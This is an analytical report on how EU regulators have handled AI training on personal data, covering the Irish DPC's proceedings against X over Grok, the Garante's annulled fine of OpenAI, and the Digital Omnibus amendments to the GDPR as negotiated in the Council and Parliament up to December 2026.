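On 8 August 2024, Ireland's DPC asked the High Court for an urgent order to suspend, restrict or prohibit the social network X's processing of its European users' public posts. X had been using the posts to train Grok, a family of models developed by xAI. The DPC said X had refused to stop or to delay the next version of Grok, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). X maintained that it complied with the GDPR and called the proposed orders "draconian".

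X agreed the same day to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August (DPC, 2024). The judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, was satisfied that the matter was urgent. She said X appeared to accept that extra safeguards were necessary but had introduced them only months after the processing began.

On 4 September, X gave a permanent undertaking to delete those data and not process them, and its lawyer said it had already deleted them. The court then struck out the case with the DPC's consent, so it never ruled on whether the training was lawful.

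The undertaking covered the posts but not any model already trained on them. The judge, quoted in the DPC's *Data Protection Commission welcomes conclusion of proceedings relating to X’s AI tool* (2024), had said she thought the data were being used to train the first Grok. If that model memorised any of the posts, deleting the dataset would not have removed them from it. On the day the case ended, the DPC asked the EDPB for its opinion.

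On 11 April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry, which could produce the reasoned decision that the court case did not. The DPC's *Data Protection Commission Announces commencement of inquiry into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2025) says the inquiry will determine whether X lawfully processed European users' public posts to train Grok. The inquiry also covers transparency. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report* lists it as ongoing, and the DPC does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026. The DPC opened a second inquiry in February 2026, but it is about sexualised images made with Grok, not training.

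The DPC has continued to persuade companies to change their training practices by asking them to. In November 2026, X confirmed that it had stopped training on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). On 4 December, the DPC (2026) said that several unnamed companies had dropped plans to train on private messages and emails reached through AI agents. It said in unusually blunt terms that such training does not comply with the GDPR. These commitments can keep data out of a model, which is far easier than removing it after training.

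### OpenAI and ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's regulator, the Garante, began investigating OpenAI after press reports of a fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). Ten days later it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April on conditions that included a public information campaign.

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on radio, television, in newspapers and online. It found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a lawful basis before it began training ChatGPT's models. It also found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante, explain its processing properly, check users' ages or run an earlier campaign.

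The Garante faulted OpenAI for failing to prove that it had settled on any lawful basis in time, so even a company with a good argument for legitimate interest can lose if it writes the assessment too late. The Garante did not decide that legitimate interest can never justify training a chatbot.

OpenAI appealed, and the Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had adopted it after ceasing to be the competent regulator.

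Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop system, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante had formally notified OpenAI of the alleged breaches. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and had sent the DPC only the files on continuing violations. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion and held that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the first regulator has already made a final decision.

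The court therefore never examined OpenAI's challenge to the finding on lawful basis. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) argues that the Garante's procedural defeat amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That is true of the fine, but no court has said that the Garante was wrong about the training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) still considers the underlying findings difficult to contest, although its author had questioned the size of the fine.

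The annulment stands, and the Garante does not appear to have appealed. The DPC, which is now responsible, continued its regulatory engagement with OpenAI in 2025, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission’s Annual Report*.

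## How the Digital Omnibus would change the rules

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Three of its amendments to the GDPR matter for AI training: a new article on legitimate interest, an exception for special category data left over in training sets, and a narrower definition of personal data. The amendments are still not law. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, agreed its own version on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament has not yet adopted a position.

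### What the Commission proposed

Article 88c would let a controller rely on legitimate interest where processing is necessary for its interests in developing and operating an AI system or model. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* calls this only a potential legitimate interest, because the controller would still have to show necessity and pass a balancing test. The data subject's interests could override the controller's, particularly where the data subject is a child. The controller would also need consent wherever another EU or national law expressly requires it.

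Under the Commission's proposed safeguards, a developer would have to minimise personal data when it selects sources and trains the model, guard against disclosure of data retained in the model, and tell people more than the GDPR normally requires. It would also have to give them an unconditional right to object, whereas Article 21 lets the controller refuse an objection on compelling grounds.

The second amendment, Article 9(2)(k), would add an exception to the ban on processing special category data, subject to conditions in a new Article 9(5). The developer must take measures to avoid collecting such data and must remove any it finds in its datasets or model. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer must instead stop the data from influencing outputs or reaching third parties.

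The third change would add a relative test to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person, even if someone else could. This part resembles the Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. But the Commission added that the information would not become personal merely because a later recipient might identify the person, which is harder to reconcile with that judgment. The Commission also wanted the power to specify, in implementing acts, when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

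The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) opposed the new definition in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The two bodies were milder on Article 88c. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides from the privacy association IAPP, they saw no need for the article, but if lawmakers kept it, they wanted more transparency and clarity on the legitimate interest assessment and the right to object. Another version of the slides records that they asked lawmakers to clarify the scope of the exception for leftover special category data.

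### How the Council dropped the AI article and brought it back

The Council's first compromise text, in February, kept Article 88c but removed the new definition of personal data. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed that change and the removal of the Commission's implementing powers on pseudonymisation in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The Council's presidency, then held by Cyprus, deleted Article 88c as well in its second compromise, dated 15 April. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* presented this as final. The headline overstated the legal effect too, because deleting the article would have left developers free to rely on Article 6(1)(f) as they do now. Agence Europe (2026) also reported that the Council had gone further than the EDPB and the EDPS, who were prepared to accept Article 88c with safeguards.

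By the third compromise, on 21 May, legitimate interest for AI appeared only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's binding articles. Il Sole 24 Ore argued that a provision in the GDPR itself might not be essential but would have given more legal certainty. Denmark complained that the package no longer simplified much. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), it cited the removal of Article 88c and the changes to the exception for special category data, but said no single change was a red line.

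Ireland took over the presidency in July and reinstated the article in a text of 3 September, as Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*. noyb points out that most of the big American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, which may be relevant. According to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), countries including Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark also kept pressing for further changes to the law, and the strongest pressure came from Germany.

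The draft of 2 October added a reference to the right to object under Article 21, which several countries had sought. Member states agreed the final version on 21 October, with the AI article now numbered 88bis.

### The three versions compared

The most detailed account of the agreed text is by Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, and the last column of the table follows it.

| Issue | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
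|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Part of the three-step test in Article 6(1)(f) | Same test, restated in Article 88c with extra safeguards | Same test, because Article 88bis refers to Article 6(1)(f) |
| Objection | Article 21: people give grounds, and the controller can refuse for compelling reasons | Unconditional right to object | Article 21, whichever lawful basis the controller uses |
| Children | Article 6(1)(f) singles them out for protection | Article 88c repeats this | Article 6(1)(f) continues to apply |
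| Special category data | Forbidden unless an existing exception applies | New exception for leftover data; remove what is found, or shield it if removal takes disproportionate effort | New exception for incidental leftovers; delete what is found, or shield it if deletion is technically impossible |
| Pseudonymised data | After *EDPS v SRB*, may not be personal for a recipient that cannot identify anyone | Not personal for a holder that cannot identify anyone, even if a later recipient could | Not personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone, but passing them to someone who can counts as processing personal data |

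The Council's version weakens the Commission's proposal most for data subjects by making the unconditional right to object voluntary. The Commission would have required every developer relying on Article 88c to offer this right. The EDPB's 2024 opinion already treats it as optional.

The Council's version seems stricter on special category data. If Cornelißen's summary is exact, a developer could keep such data only when deleting them is technically impossible, whereas the Commission's version would also allow it when deletion took too much effort. Either version would give developers an exception they lack today. The Cologne court had to borrow a rule about search engines to explain why Meta could train on sensitive posts about other people. A court applying the new exception would not need that rule.

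The exception would not cover deliberate collection, such as scraping a patients' forum for health data to build a medical chatbot. A general web scrape is harder to classify, because the developer knows that a large scrape will collect sensitive data but not where they will be. If Hong and colleagues' sample was typical, for example, CommonPool holds about 142,000 items that link a full name to a sensitive fact. Lawmakers probably mean the exception to cover such scrapes, since it would otherwise be of little use to developers of general-purpose models.

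The duty to delete also gives developers an incentive to search less thoroughly, because it applies only to data they find. The Commission's requirement to take preventive measures would limit this incentive, but regulators would have to decide how much searching is enough.

The Council left the definition of personal data in Article 4(1) unchanged and put a narrower rule on pseudonymised data in a new Article 25a. A company that processes data on someone else's behalf would always remain subject to the GDPR, and the EDPB would explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes the rule as another way to make AI training easier.

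Article 25a would matter most to a developer that buys structured data, such as hospital records with the names replaced by codes. It would change little for scraped text, which is full of names and other clues to identity. It also does not seem to settle whether a trained model is personal data, since a model can output a memorised phone number without any separate key.

### Does Article 88bis decide the balance in advance?

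noyb says that it does. On its reading, the Council would automatically assume that a company has an overriding legitimate interest whenever it trains or uses AI, so that commercial interests would generally prevail over people's fundamental rights. Cornelißen reads the same article as leaving the balancing test in place.

In Cornelißen's paraphrase, Article 88bis lets controllers process personal data for the development and operation of AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). This wording supports Cornelißen's reading, because Article 6(1)(f) includes the balancing test, and allowing controllers to rely on that test doesn't mean they have passed it. The Commission's version is clearer still, because it repeats that the data subject's interests can override the controller's. noyb's claim that AI processing would "automatically" be lawful is therefore hard to defend.

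noyb does have a better argument available. Courts tend to assume that lawmakers intend a new provision to change something, and developers can already rely on legitimate interest if they pass the test. A judge might conclude that the purpose of Article 88bis was to favour AI. The Cologne court already gave Meta's interest extra weight because of the aims of the AI Act, which is a separate law. An article on AI inside the GDPR would be a stronger reason to do the same.

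EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a comment on the February text, makes this point more carefully than noyb did. It warns that a special rule risks creating a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. This seems about right, because Article 88bis could favour the developer in close cases, though it would not make plainly excessive collection lawful.

noyb also objects that the Council's safeguards, references to Article 21 and to the general duty in Article 24 to put suitable measures in place, would apply anyway. This is largely true. The one possible addition is that Article 21 would cover AI processing on any lawful basis, according to Cornelißen. Today it covers only legitimate interest and public-interest tasks, so someone whose data a company uses under a contract might gain a right to object. For training based on legitimate interest, nothing would change.

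noyb is on firmer ground about the article's breadth. It covers the operation of AI systems as well as their development, so it would reach well beyond the training of large models. A retailer that uses an AI system to sort its customers could invoke it too.

### The case for the change

Supporters mainly want legal certainty. CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, counts Article 88c among the proposal's gains in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) because it confirms that large-scale training does not always require consent. CERRE says uncertainty has held back AI development in Europe. It also warns that parts of the Digital Omnibus could make the rules diverge between countries again. One likely cause is the clause that preserves national laws requiring consent, since these laws may differ.

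The problem with this argument is that Article 88bis would settle only the part of the test that is least in doubt. The EDPB already accepts that developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest, and the Court of Justice has accepted commercial interests in general. Developers are unsure about necessity and balance, which the article leaves to be judged case by case. If the article leaves the test intact, it adds only a little certainty. It could add a lot only by making the balancing test easier to pass, but that would reduce protection, and its supporters say the article does not do that.

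Article 88c could still bring a modest gain. Supervisory authorities have disagreed in the past, and a clear statement in the GDPR would stop any of them from insisting on consent as a matter of principle. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* similarly treats Article 88c as a clarification that does not transform the law. It adds that people generally do not expect anyone to train models on their data, which would continue to count against developers.

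Competitiveness is the other main argument. White reports that Thomas Byrne, Ireland's European affairs minister, said the Council's package as a whole would cut compliance costs and boost innovation. *Digital omnibus* (2026), by the technology industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE, called the Commission's proposal a necessary first step but still largely an administrative clean-up.

noyb replies that the change would mostly help American companies, which have more data and more capital than their European rivals. That is plausible for a company like Meta, which holds years of its users' posts. A European start-up that scrapes the open web might benefit as well, but it would still have to pay for the computing power. Neither side offers much evidence of how many European models the present law has prevented, so the competitiveness argument remains largely a matter of judgement.

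### Objections from member states and critics

Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to singling out AI at all, according to Ströbele Romero. The GDPR applies the same rules whatever technology a company uses, partly so that lawmakers need not amend it for every new invention. If two insurers analysed the same customer records, one with an AI system and the other with ordinary statistics, only the first could cite Article 88bis, although the effect on customers might be identical. Supporters could answer that AI raises its own problems, such as memorisation, that justify special rules. This argument is stronger for the Commission's version, which contains safeguards aimed at those problems, than for the Council's, which mostly refers to general duties.

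Spain, by contrast, wanted companies to keep justifying their use of real people's data and to anonymise it. This is close to the necessity step of the existing test, which Article 88bis should preserve anyway.

ZTFR doubts that a right to object helps much once a developer has trained a model, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. The Commission's unconditional right would have the same weakness. The right would work if people learned of the training in advance and had time to respond, as Meta's users did in 2025. But Article 88c does not require a waiting period, and people whose data a developer has scraped may never hear about the training. A late objection can still keep someone's data out of the next model.

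### How Germany voted

noyb says the Council approved the text with Germany's support. Rudl, writing for the news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany voted against it, together with Austria and Estonia. Cornelißen gives the same three countries but takes them from netzpolitik.org, so this is not independent confirmation.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because governments voted on the whole package. Germany wanted looser data protection rules than the Council was prepared to accept. In the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a collection of comments from March, it asked to exclude small and medium-sized companies and low-risk processing from the GDPR where EU and international law allow. Ströbele Romero, citing Politico, says Germany held up a vote in late September and put forward a similar idea. Rudl says the reasons for its eventual vote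 included the lack of an impact assessment and the rules on cookie banners. Cornelißen adds that Germany thought trade secrets were too weakly protected. None of these objections concerns the AI article.

So Germany most likely supported Article 88bis but voted against the package that contained it. noyb's account of Germany's vote is therefore probably wrong, or at least misleading, though it is probably right about Germany's view of AI training. The vote also doesn't reliably show what other countries think of the AI article, since Spain, Bulgaria and Latvia had all criticised the article but are not among the three countries reported to have voted no.

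### What Parliament may do

Two members lead Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, and they want nearly opposite things. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, said at an event in the autumn that there could be no compromises on data protection and she could not imagine Europe becoming more competitive by eroding fundamental rights. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), called for real deregulation. According to Ströbele Romero, she argued that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Salla shares some of noyb's worry about who would benefit. She would like European companies to be the ones using European data, and wants the EU to raise the matter in trade talks so that American companies at least have to pay.

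They nevertheless published a joint draft report on 25 June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says the report largely keeps an earlier draft's safeguards for data subjects' rights and automated decisions. Other members then tabled more than 1,500 amendments.

noyb's *Ranking* (2026) graded over 1,000 of these, the ones that concern the GDPR and the EU's ePrivacy rules. It found that the EPP's amendments did most to weaken privacy, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left had clearly positive scores and the liberal Renew group came out at zero. noyb decided for itself what counts as good for privacy, and the scores cover far more than AI. They do suggest that the disagreement between Kaljurand and Salla runs through the whole Parliament.

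The Digital Omnibus was still in the legislative process on 3 December 2026, as Pliauškaitė notes in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It can't begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission until then, and any of the provisions could change again. Until a final text takes effect, developers have to comply with the GDPR as it stands.
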